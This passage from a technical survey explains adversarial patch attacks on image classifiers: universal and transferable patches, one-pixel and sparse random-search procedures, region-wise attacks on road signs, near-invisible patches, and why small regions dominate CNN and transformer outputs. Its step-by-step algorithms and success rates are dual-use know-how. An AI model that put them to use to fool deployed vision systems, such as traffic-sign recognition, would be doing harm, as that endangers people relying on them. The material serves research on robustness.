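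EOT makes a patch robust only to the kinds of change that the attacker samples. Brown and colleagues do not give the ranges they used, but they advise anyone printing their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees to match that work, shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction, and kept its size fixed.

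More recent attackers sample a wider range of changes. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and scaled it to between 25% and 125% of its original size. They also sheared it, varied its brightness and contrast, added noise, and bent it with simulated creases like those in clothing.

A universal patch takes more computation to make than a patch for a single photograph. Pintor and colleagues ran 5,000 passes over 20 photographs with three models, or 300,000 gradient computations for each patch. LaVAN needs at most 10,000 for a single photograph, but the attacker has to start again for the next one. A finished universal patch can be added to any number of photographs without further computation, and Brown and colleagues point out that one attacker could publish it online for others to print.

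### How large a universal patch has to be

Brown and colleagues used "toaster" as the target and five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed patches under three conditions:

| Condition | Models used to compute the patch | Models used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box ensemble | All five | The same five, averaged |
| White-box single model | One | The same one |
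| Black-box | Four | The fifth |

Their control was the toaster photograph mentioned earlier. They tested each patch at a range of sizes, each time on 400 test photographs and at random positions, and plotted success against area. Karmon and colleagues read those curves as showing that a white-box patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests. A patch disguised as an ordinary design needs to cover about 35%.

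A patch covering ten per cent of a 299 × 299-pixel image is a square of about 95 × 95 pixels. Naseer and colleagues decided against placing a patch that large at random on the whole ImageNet validation set because it would have covered too much of the main objects. Some of Brown and colleagues' random placements must have done so. However, the toaster photograph hid as much of the scene as a computed patch of the same size and did much worse, so covering the object cannot explain most of the patch's success.

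Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches, but kept them at 42 × 42 pixels. In each round they drew one of 100 training photographs and a random position, and stopped once the target label had reached 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target labels in each domain and tested them in the bottom-right corner of 100 new photographs. The table compares the results with those for a patch made for a single photograph.

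| 42 × 42 patch on Inception v3 | Target at 90% confidence or more | Target is the top label | Original label displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph and position, network domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, network domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, image domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Universal patches, which work on any photograph, produced much lower confidence in the target than the single-photograph patch, but the target ranked first about as often. Restricting the patch to valid pixel values had a larger effect on that rate, reducing it from 89% to 74.1%. The comparison with the single-photograph patch is only approximate, because that test used random target labels and the universal patches used only 14.

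In a separate test of position, Karmon and colleagues moved each network-domain patch across every second pixel of the test photographs. The target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, but in the corner test it reached that level on only 43% of photographs. Either the corner was an unusually weak position or the tests differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

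The averages also hide large differences between labels. The image-domain patch for "baseball" gave its target an average score above 0.9 on most kinds of photograph, while the "volcano" patch averaged below 0.5 on all of them. Nearly every patch did poorly on photographs of an academic gown. Karmon and colleagues, who had only 14 targets to go on, guess that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture, such as the surface of a baseball, than one that depends on overall shape, such as a volcano. Because targets differ this much, a success rate for one, including the much-used toaster, may be a poor guide to the rate for others.

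Karmon and colleagues needed only 2% of the image, compared with 10% for Brown and colleagues, a difference they attribute to dropping the requirements of a physical attack. Their universal patch always had the same size and orientation and had to fool only one network. Brown and colleagues' patch had to work despite rotation and changes of scale, and in the ensemble condition it had to fool five networks at once. The loss functions also differed. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so their experiments don't show how much of the extra area each one accounts for.

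### The printed toaster

Brown and colleagues printed a patch on a standard colour printer and placed it in real scenes. Their evidence is a video and the pair of banana photographs described at the start. They do not say how many scenes they tried or how often the patch failed, so the photographs show that a printed universal patch can work, but not how reliably.

It was also a white-box attack, because the sticker came from the ensemble condition and VGG16, the model that labelled the photograph "toaster", was one of the five models used to compute it. The only physical test on a model outside those five used the Demitasse phone application and needed a larger sticker.

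Later work did count how many attempts with printed patches succeeded. In *IAP*, a paper on patches that blend into the picture, Dutta and Zhang (2025) printed patches and photographed them with five kinds of object, taking five pictures of each from various viewpoints. On average, 70% of the attempts caused an error. The sample is small, and any wrong label counted as an error, which is easier to achieve than the specific label "toaster".

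### Models the attacker has never seen

An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients can make a patch using substitute models and try to transfer it to the target. Using several substitutes may help, because a patch that fools them all may rely on something they have in common and so fool another model too. To make such a patch, the attacker adds up the losses of all the substitutes in each step. Brown and colleagues test this in their black-box condition and report that the patch has to be much larger than one made for a single known image and model.

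Their test may have been fairly easy, because VGG16 and VGG19 are two versions of the same design. Whenever one of them was the unseen fifth model, the patch had been trained partly on the other. Dutta and Zhang found that how well their patches transferred depended partly on how similar the attacked model's architecture was to that of the model used to make the patch.

In a larger test, Pintor and colleagues computed ten patches, each with its own target, on an ensemble of AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch measured 50 × 50 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, about 5% of the area. They then applied all ten to 5,000 photographs, rotating and shifting the patches at random.

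| Model | Used to compute the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target is the top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

The targeted attack mostly failed on the unseen models. The patch still pushed the output in the intended direction, since the target was among GoogLeNet's five highest-scoring labels on 32.6% of the photographs. Accuracy also fell by roughly 20 to 28 percentage points, but the computed content doesn't account for all of that drop, because Pintor and colleagues found that randomly generated patches lowered accuracy as well.

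Models trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set varied in their resistance to the patches. Pintor and colleagues examined three of them in detail. The best model's accuracy dropped only from 83.8% to 77.4%, and it ranked the target class first on 0.8% of photographs. The weakest ranked the target class first on 10.4%, about as often as Inception v3 did.

Transfer could be higher than these results show, since the three training models are small and old and each patch was computed from only 20 photographs. An attacker with a more varied collection of models would probably do better. Still, the fall from 26–61% on known models to 2–11% on unseen standard ones is far larger than any loss Karmon and colleagues found from requiring a patch to work on new photographs.

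Researchers still test patches on models that were not used to compute them. *CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, computes patches on six models and tests them on a seventh. When patches were computed on a single model, the cross-shaped patch transferred to other models most consistently, possibly because it was less closely fitted to that model.

### Universal patches on newer classifiers

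Almost all the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compute how they relate to one another. White-box patches can still fool these newer models. Dutta and Zhang reran the attacks of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues on two older convolutional networks and two sizes of Swin Transformer, a widely used design from 2021. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with "toaster" as the target and a patch of 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image.

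| White-box attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 99.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Karmon and colleagues' method | 100% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100% |

The figures are the shares of photographs labelled "toaster", and the transformers do no better than the older networks. The figures are limited evidence about universal patches, because the patch is larger than the 10% that was enough in 2017, and Dutta and Zhang do not state whether they used one patch in the style of Brown and colleagues for all 1,000 photographs or computed a new one for each.

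*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports much weaker results. Its comparison of attacks at 64 × 64 pixels includes a white-box method listed only as "Patch", apparently that of Brown and colleagues, which had an attack success rate of 20.91% and produced the target label in 11.31% of cases. The smaller patch may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Both papers introduce a new attack and include the older method only for comparison, and a baseline's score depends heavily on how carefully it is trained. Computing a universal patch for one photograph at a time would make its score too high, while training it too briefly would make it too low.

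Cools and colleagues tested newer models, including one built on DINOv3, a vision transformer released in 2025. They retrained four transformers to decide whether a picture contained a person, then measured how often a patch made each model miss the person. The rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, with 65.17% for DINOv3. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they list a separate number of training steps for each target model, which suggests that they computed a new patch for each one and transferred only the method.

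The task was also much easier for the attacker than the ImageNet tests, because there were only two labels and the patches, which were placed at random, covered 30% to 60% of the picture. The published results don't compare these patches with plain ones of the same size, so the patches may simply have hidden some of the people the models missed.

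## Choosing the position, shape and appearance of the changed region

The patches in the last section sat wherever a researcher or a random number had put them. An attacker can also choose the place, and search for the mask $m$ and the content $d$ together:

$$\max_{m \in M}\ \max_{d \in [0,1]^n}\ L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot d;\,\theta),\,y\big)$$

The inner search, over colours, is the PGD loop again. The outer search, over masks, is harder because a mask contains only zeros and ones. The gradient predicts how the loss will respond to a small change, such as moving a colour value from 0.50 to 0.51, but a mask cannot change that gradually. Even moving a patch sideways by one pixel uncovers a whole column of the photograph and covers another. The gradient does show which pixels would affect the loss most if changed slightly, but the attacker intends to overwrite those pixels completely.

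Trying every mask is practical only when there are few of them. A 20 × 20 pixel patch has 42,025 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, so trying them all could still be feasible. But the number of ways to choose 50 separate pixels from the same image has 171 digits.

### Searching for separate pixels

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues uses the gradient as a rough guide anyway. The attacker needs white-box access to rank the pixels, changes the top-ranked ones, computes the ranking again and repeats. (Eykholt and colleagues used gradients differently to place their road-sign stickers, with a penalty that shrinks most changes to zero.)

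Su and colleagues needed only the network's output probabilities for their one-pixel attack. They searched by differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate answers and combines them to make new ones. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. To push a CIFAR-10 picture towards a chosen label, the attacker follows these steps:

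1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Make one child for each candidate: pick three candidates at random and add half the difference between two of them to the third.
3. Insert each child's pixel into the picture, query the network, and replace the parent if the child gives the target a higher probability.
4. Stop when the target's probability passes 50%, or after 100 rounds.

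That comes to at most 40,400 queries for one target label. (The preprint's formula for step 2 has a plus sign where differential evolution normally has a minus. With a plus, the coordinates would roughly double each round and run off the picture, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Su and colleagues attacked 500 pictures on each of three networks, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine attempts worked. In the final published version, the attack succeeded on 67.97% of pictures from Kaggle's edition of CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of 74.03% in the wrong label. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists the rates for the three networks as 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53%. Other figures still circulate because the preprints differed. For example, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer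 Vision* (2018) quotes 70.97% and a confidence of 97.47%.

The Kaggle edition of CIFAR-10 probably made the attack look stronger than it is, because many of its pictures are rotated, clipped or blurred, or already contain a few bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, in a more restricted test, the success rates were only 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. On ImageNet, changing one pixel changed the label given by AlexNet, an older network, for 16.04% of the images, with an average confidence of 22.91%. Some of the successes may also be pictures that the network had already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only attacks on correctly classified pictures, and presents this as a departure from the original study.

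It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the search, since Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's randomly chosen pixels had often worked too.

A simpler search turned out to work much better when the attacker may change more than one pixel. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, used plain random search, which also needs only the model's output scores:

1. Pick 50 pixels at random and set each of their colour values to either 0 or 1.
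2. Swap some of them for other pixels, again with random extreme colours.
3. Query the model, and keep the new set only if the correct label's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Every candidate is a valid set of 50 pixels, so the attacker never has to handle half-selected pixels. The table compares this search with others on ImageNet photographs, where 50 pixels make up 0.1% of the image. Each figure is the share of photographs the model misclassified under attack, including those it misclassifies without an attack (typically about a quarter of all photographs for models of this kind).

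| Attack on 50 pixels | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-map variant | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD adapted to limit the number of pixels | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Saliency-map variant, gradient estimated by querying | 10,000 queries | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| CornerSearch, an earlier black-box search | 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

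Black-box attacks rarely beat white-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Croce and colleagues attribute this one's success to the discrete set of masks, in which gradient methods get stuck. The saliency-map variant did slightly better with an estimated gradient than with the exact one, which fits the idea that the exact gradient is a poor guide to large changes.

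Sparse-RS needed far fewer than 10,000 queries for most photographs. With 150 pixels, it fooled VGG16 on every photograph that VGG16 had originally classified correctly, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

Croce and colleagues explain this efficiency with a simplified model, a linear classifier whose $d$ inputs are each 0 or 1. Finding the best $k$ inputs to flip would take about $d$ queries, one to measure each input's weight. But the attacker can usually settle for any $k$ inputs from among the best $m$. If the search swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

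$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

For $d$ = 150,528 (the number of values in the image), $k$ = 50 and $m$ = 10,000, this is about 4,500 queries, or 3% of the number needed to measure every weight. Real networks are not linear, so the result only roughly explains why the search can succeed without finding the best pixels.

### Why scattered pixels are hard to make as an object

Changing scattered pixels is mainly useful to an attacker who can edit the image file. To reproduce the changes in front of a camera, the attacker would have to place a dot in the scene for each chosen pixel and align it with that pixel.

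Suppose a road sign 75 cm across spans 60 pixels in the picture. One pixel then corresponds to a dot 1.25 cm wide. From half the distance, the same dot covers four pixels. From twice the distance, it covers a quarter of one, and the camera averages it with its surroundings, so a white dot on a black surface becomes dark grey. Even at the right distance, a slight sideways movement spreads the dot over several pixels. The chosen pixels may also fall on different objects, such as the sign, a tree behind it and the sky, which shift relative to each other in the picture as the camera moves.

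A connected region is less affected by these problems. Its parts move together, most of its pixels lie away from its edges, and it can be printed as a single sheet. The attacker also has far fewer placements to search, because they only have to position one shape.

### Moving a patch while changing its content

Croce and colleagues adapted their random search to square patches. At each step, the search either moves the patch to a random nearby position or recolours a small square inside it, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The moves get shorter over time. They compared it with a method by Rao, Stutz and Schiele that also optimises location and content, but uses PGD for the content, with either full white-box access or a gradient estimated by querying.

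| Goal and patch | Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 20 × 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) | Random search, 10,000 queries | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| | PGD, estimated gradient, 10,000 queries | 55.1% | 40.6% |
| | PGD, white-box | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| One random target, 40 × 40 pixels (3.2%) | Random search, 50,000 queries | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| | PGD, estimated gradient, 50,000 queries | 23.9% | 18.4% |
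| | PGD, white-box | 99.4% | 94.8% |

The white-box attacker does better here too, because a patch has few possible positions but many colour values, and gradients are good for optimising colour values. Without gradients, the number of queries needed depends heavily on the attacker's goal. The median untargeted attack took about 430 queries on both VGG16 and ResNet-50, while the median targeted attack took 14,407 and 34,775 respectively.

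These comparisons are between search methods, so they do not show how much better a chosen position is than a random one. For a white-box attacker who can change 2% of the image, choosing the position probably helps only modestly, because Naseer and colleagues' randomly placed patches already made Inception v3 misclassify about 85% of the photographs it would otherwise have classified correctly. Position should matter more when the patch is smaller or queries are limited.

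An attacker doesn't choose the position of a universal patch but can still compute its content by random search. Croce and colleagues made 50 × 50 patches for ten target labels, using 100,000 queries for each, and pasted them at random positions on new photographs. VGG16 gave the target label in 70.8% of cases. Patches computed on a ResNet and transferred to VGG16 succeeded in at most 3.3%, so querying the attacked model can make up for much of the weakness of transfer described in the last section.

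Sparse-RS can also change a frame, a thin border around the image. The frame's position is fixed, so the attacker searches only for its colours. A border two pixels wide covers 3.5% of a 224 × 224 image, more than a 40 × 40 patch, but leaves the middle of the image untouched. Croce and colleagues report very high success rates for such frames. But in a physical attack, the border would have to stay at the edge of the camera's view, which would probably mean attaching something to the camera.

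### Halving a region until it is small enough

Luo and Xu (2019), in *Region-Wise Attack*, simplified the content instead, to one flat colour, and put the queries into finding a position and shape. For an untargeted attack they start with the whole picture:

1. Choose a colour and cover the entire picture with it.
2. Consider the left, right, top and bottom halves of the coloured region as candidates.
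3. Query the model with each candidate, and keep the half that gives the true label the lowest probability.
4. Repeat until the region is small enough. If the attack fails, start again with another colour.

Six halvings leave 1/64 of the image, or about 1.6%, which was the limit in their tests. Each halving takes four queries, so each colour needs only 24. A second version also considers pairs of diagonally opposite quarters, so the final region can consist of separate pieces.

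Halving the covered region suits untargeted attacks because covering the whole picture certainly hides the true label. Covering everything rarely produces one particular wrong label, so for targeted attacks Luo and Xu enlarge a small region instead. They try a small square at positions across the picture, keep the positions where the target label's probability is highest, and repeatedly double the region in whichever direction raises that probability most.

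Both methods were tested on CIFAR-10 and a set of pictures of German traffic signs, and compared with an exhaustive search over all positions. The table gives success rates, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Pictures and goal | Exhaustive search | One connected region | Separate pieces allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 93.2% (4,410) | 92.6% (432) | 97.4% (864) |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 83.0% (12,936) | 82.3% (568) | 89.4% (1,224) |
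| Traffic signs, any wrong label | 92.6% (16,507) | 91.7% (504) | 96.5% (1,080) |
| Traffic signs, random target | 82.5% (25,368) | 81.2% (672) | 87.2% (1,436) |

The connected version comes within 1.3 percentage points of the exhaustive search's success rate with at most a tenth of the queries, even though keeping only the best half at each step could discard the best small region early on. The success rates are surprisingly high for an attack that uses blocks of flat colour, but Luo and Xu measured them on small images and two models they trained themselves.

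Position also affects whether an attack still works when the patch is placed slightly off target. Karmon and colleagues' patch failed when it moved by one pixel, so Luo and Xu shift each finished region in eight directions and choose the position where most of the shifted copies still work. They also score candidate regions by their average effect over many photographs of the same object. They stuck the resulting shapes on real road signs, and in a small set of example photographs a 50 km/h sign was classified as "straight drive" at every distance and angle shown. Without these adjustments, the attack failed when the camera moved by a metre and 15 degrees.

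To measure the success rate more reliably, the researchers photographed each of three signs 100 times and altered the blur and contrast in software. The adjustments raised the targeted success rate from 63–65% to 87–90%. These tests measure the effect of image quality more than the effect of viewpoint.

### Patches that look like something else

A strong patch usually looks like colourful noise. An attacker can make it less suspicious by starting from an ordinary picture and keeping the patch similar to it. Brown and colleagues camouflaged patches this way, but the patches had to be much larger than undisguised ones to work as well.

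Later methods use image-generating networks to make the changed region look natural. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2025) alter a single picture with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. They report that the patches work about as well as the best unnatural-looking ones, and they built a collection of more than a thousand images by photographing T-shirts carrying such patches. Another option is to change the material. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) attack traffic-sign recognition with fluorescent ink instead of conspicuous stickers.

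Such patches look harmless, but they still cover part of the scene with something new. Making the changed region look untouched is harder, particularly in a targeted attack, which tends to need larger changes. According to Dutta and Zhang, earlier attempts to make the changes completely invisible were limited to untargeted attacks.

### IAP: choosing position and content for low visibility

IAP, short for "invisible adversarial patch", is Dutta and Zhang's white-box, targeted attack on a single known image. It puts no bound on the size of the change and tries to hide large changes where people are unlikely to see them. To choose a position, it gives every pixel two numbers. The first, $J$, comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to map which parts of a picture support the current label. The second, $\sigma$, measures how much the picture varies around that pixel. The patch goes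 where this sum over its area is largest:

$$G = \sum_{\text{patch}} J \cdot (\sigma + \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant. (The paper equivalently writes the second factor as division by a "sensitivity" of $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$.) The sum is higher for textured areas that the model relies on, such as an animal's fur. IAP computes $\sigma$ as the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. A sharp vertical edge varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so its $\sigma$ is low. This keeps the patch away from edges where people would notice a change.

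For the discrete search, the attacker computes both maps once and then adds up the scores for each position, without querying the model again. This is still the slowest part of the attack, which takes about 19 seconds per image on a large Swin Transformer.

The content starts as the original pixels. The loss rewards the target label, penalises the true one and adds a penalty for visible change, with more weight in smooth areas. The update rule then protects the colours:

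$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\,\bar g \odot d \odot (\sigma+\lambda)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged over red, green and blue. The formula multiplies all three channels by the same factor, although Dutta and Zhang describe it as changing them by the same amount. A brown pixel with values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 might become 0.72, 0.48 and 0.24, a brighter shade of the same brown. A completely black pixel could never change, because its values are all zero.

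Dutta and Zhang compared IAP with other attacks in the "toaster" test described in the last section, where the patch covers 14% of the image. They measured visibility with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover all four models.

| Attack | Labelled "toaster" | SSIM within the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 97.9–100% | 0.002–0.01 |
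| Karmon and colleagues' method | 93.6–100% | 0.002–0.01 |
| GDPA, which blends in generated patches | 83.7–93.7% | 0.31–0.39 |
| PGD inside a mask, changes of at most 16/255 | 70.5–98.8% | 0.79–0.81 |
| IAP | 99.1–99.6% | 0.90–0.98 |

Similarity scores are imperfect measures of what people see, so Dutta and Zhang also tested whether 28 people with a background in machine learning could spot the attacks. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, half made with IAP and half with masked PGD, and said whether the left image, the right one, both or neither had been attacked. They correctly picked out the IAP image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for masked PGD. This is good evidence that IAP's changes are hard to see on a screen, since the viewers knew what to look for and had the original beside each attacked image, but each person judged only ten IAP pairs.

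The update rule accounts for most of the attack's invisibility. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser, the success rate rose from 99.4% to 100% but structural similarity (SSIM) fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Changing the weight of the visibility penalty, even to zero, made almost no difference.

### Area against visibility

Dutta and Zhang varied the patch size on the larger transformer and found that bigger patches were more successful and less visible up close.

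| Patch area | Labelled "toaster" | SSIM within the patch | SSIM of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 0.992 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 |

A larger patch lets the attack spread the same effect over more pixels and change each one less. The score for the whole image barely varies with patch size, because a smaller patch alters fewer pixels but alters each one more. At a fixed size, a higher success rate comes with more visible changes. With a 6% patch, running the search for 3,500 rounds instead of 500 raised success from 86.0% to 98.6% and lowered the SSIM within the patch from 0.870 to 0.834.

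IAP also works without the target model's gradients. In a black-box version, the attacker uses a substitute model to choose the position and create an initial patch, then refines the patch with up to 12,000 queries to the target. Across five models, 89% to 97% of images were misclassified, though the patches were more visible than most of the white-box ones.

Dutta and Zhang did not test printed versions of the least visible patches. The printed patches described in the last section started from a picture of a sticker, which is a much easier disguise to print, and had to work at any of four positions.

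An invisible patch would be hard to turn into a physical object because its content is a slightly altered copy of one photograph. A printed copy would have to match the colour of the surrounding surface and line up with its texture, even as the light and the camera moved. Dutta and Zhang say the method needs further adaptation before it is reliable in physical settings.

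## Why a small region can decide the label

A patch covering 2% of an image can change its label while the other 98% stays the same, and the total size of the change does not explain why. Suppose a classifier's score for a wrong label were a weighted sum of the values in a 224 × 224 colour image, with every weight either 1 or −1. An attacker could then raise the score by at most the $L_1$ norm of the change. In the earlier worked comparison, that norm was about 4,722 for a change of 8/255 to every value and at most 3,072 for a 32 × 32 patch, so the patch would be the weaker attack if every value counted equally.

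A change of about 5/255 to every value would also add 3,072 units, and it might still be strong enough, since fainter changes often fool undefended networks. Smaller regions give clearer evidence. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), Fu, Zhang and colleagues changed a single square of 16 × 16 pixels by no more than 8/255, and the accuracy of the convolutional network ResNet-50 fell from roughly three quarters to 51.16%. With equal weights, that change adds at most 768 × 8/255, or 24 units. Spread over the whole picture, 24 units would move each value by about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 255. An image file cannot record a change that small, and it could hardly make the network get a third of its correct answers wrong.

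Real networks must therefore respond much more strongly to some regions than to others. Fu and colleagues looked for such a region by picking the square where ResNet-50's gradient was largest. The response also isn't proportional to the strength of the change. When they removed the limit of 8/255 on how much each value could change, accuracy fell only to 24.00%.

### The salience dispute

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how researchers set up the task. A photograph may show several things but has only one label in the dataset, so a network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" item. They believe that a patch exploits this by being much more salient than any real object. This would explain why their computed patch worked so much better than their photograph of a toaster.

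They also predicted that a model that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and still label the other objects correctly. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near the top-left corner of pictures given to DETR. DETR is an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. In its most affected version, average precision, a standard score for finding objects and locating them correctly, fell from 54.41 to 2.07. The score excluded boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the detector had lost objects elsewhere in the scene.

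That patch was computed to hide other objects, so the prediction could still hold for an ordinary toaster patch. But DETR does not have to choose one label per image, so competition for a single label cannot be the only reason a patch has effects far from its location.

Karmon and colleagues dispute the salience explanation more directly. They took their 28 universal patches, put each in the bottom-right corner of 100 photographs, and tried to repair the resulting 2,800 images:

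1. Compute the gradient over the whole patched image, and change every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the original label.
2. Repeat until the network returns to that label, adding up the absolute size of the changes at each pixel.
3. Find the 42 × 42 window with the most repair activity, measured by its largest value or by its sum.
4. Check whether that window overlaps the patch.

They also ran a version that pushed the image away from the patch's target label. The repairs rarely concentrated on the patch, although one would expect them to if it dominated the network's response. When a patch had changed a sports car's label to "iPod" at 98% confidence, the repairs strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch. Across both versions, the most active window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 0.7% of cases on most measures. The exception was the sum for patches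 with valid pixel values, at 5.2% and 5.4%.

A window placed at random would overlap a patch in that corner about 2.7% of the time, so most of these rates are below chance. This is partly because the main object, which the repairs strengthen, is seldom in the corner.

The test measures which pixels would most easily change the answer with the patch in place, not which pixels caused the answer. For example, if a feature has strength $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and the patch raises $s$ from −5 to 10, the strength rises from 0.007 to 0.99995. Removing the patch would return it to 0.007. But the curve is almost flat at $s = 10$, with a gradient of about 0.00005, so a repair guided by gradients would target other pixels.

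Computing the patch may also have shrunk the gradient inside it, since the search keeps changing those pixels until further small changes barely help. In patches limited to valid values, pixels can get stuck at 0 or 1 while the gradient is still large, which might explain why only these patches exceeded the chance rate.

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "salient". Brown and colleagues mean that the patch outweighs the rest of the image in deciding the label, while Karmon and colleagues mean that it has a large gradient. A patch can decide the label without having a large gradient. The gradient result suggests to defenders that a gradient map may fail to locate the patch, but it does not show that the patch has little influence.

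The result also depends on the network. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measured gradients on patched images for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size. The patch was a 16 × 16 pixel square covering 0.51% of the image. On ResNet-50 it contained 0.42% of the total gradient towards the true class, slightly less than its share of the area. On DeiT-small it contained 1.98%, almost four times its share. The largest gradient value fell inside the patch in 0.17% of cases on ResNet-50 and 8.3% on DeiT-small.

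### How a convolutional network adds up local evidence

Each small filter in a convolutional network gives a response at every position in the image. Most networks pass on positive responses unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so a response has no built-in upper limit. Max pooling, which VGG16 uses, then keeps only the largest response in each block of neighbouring positions, so one strong local response can replace several ordinary ones.

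ResNet-50 ends with average pooling. For a 224 × 224 image, its last set of filters produces a 7 × 7 grid, and the network averages the 49 positions before computing the logits. Because that last step is linear, each logit is itself an average of 49 local scores (plus a constant):

$$Z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c \cdot a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of filter responses at position $i$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and constant for class $c$. Suppose 48 positions each favour "banana" over "toaster" by 5 points, and the position under the patch favours "toaster" by 300. The average is then (300 − 240)/49, or about 1.2 points in favour of "toaster". One extreme value can outweigh all the others in an average, and ordinary training does little to limit such values because real photographs seldom produce them. Some defences, described later, cap these local scores or restrict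 how many a patch can affect.

In a real network, the positions respond to overlapping areas of the image, so a patch affects several of them. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fooled ResNets more often than patches near the edge. This was still true when they used only photographs with the subject in a corner, so it doesn't happen only because most photographs have their subject in the middle. They suggest the reason is that central pixels feed into more of the network's units.

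### How one tile can take over a transformer

A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra "class token" that collects evidence for the label. In each layer, every token $i$ receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

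The network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token. Each is a list of numbers, and the query and key have length $d$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$.

If all the match scores $s_{ij}$ are equal, each of the 197 tokens gets about 0.5% of the weight. If one token's score is 10 higher than the rest, its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+196)$, or 99.1%. A patch whose token gets this weight for every query replaces nearly all the information passing through that part of the layer with its own in a single step, but in a convolutional network a patch's influence has to spread through many layers.

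One key can match almost every query because of how the queries and keys are arranged. Lovisotto and colleagues observed that the queries tend to lie close together, as do the keys, with a gap between the two groups. An attacker who moves one key across the gap makes it the best match for most of the queries. In a simplified simulation, this took a smaller change when the tokens had more dimensions, when their average was further from zero, and when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights. Training greatly increases those weights. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the combined query and key matrix could stretch its input by a factor of at most 0.80 before training and 175.28 after it.

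An ordinary gradient attack largely misses this route. The gradient through a layer has one part that comes from changing the values and another from changing the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention part was typically about 20 times smaller, because the exponential formula is nearly flat when one weight is already close to 0 or 1. They therefore gave the attack an extra term that directly raises the match scores between the patch's key and the queries. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner that covered exactly one tile. The table gives accuracy. ViT-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers with the same design but different training.

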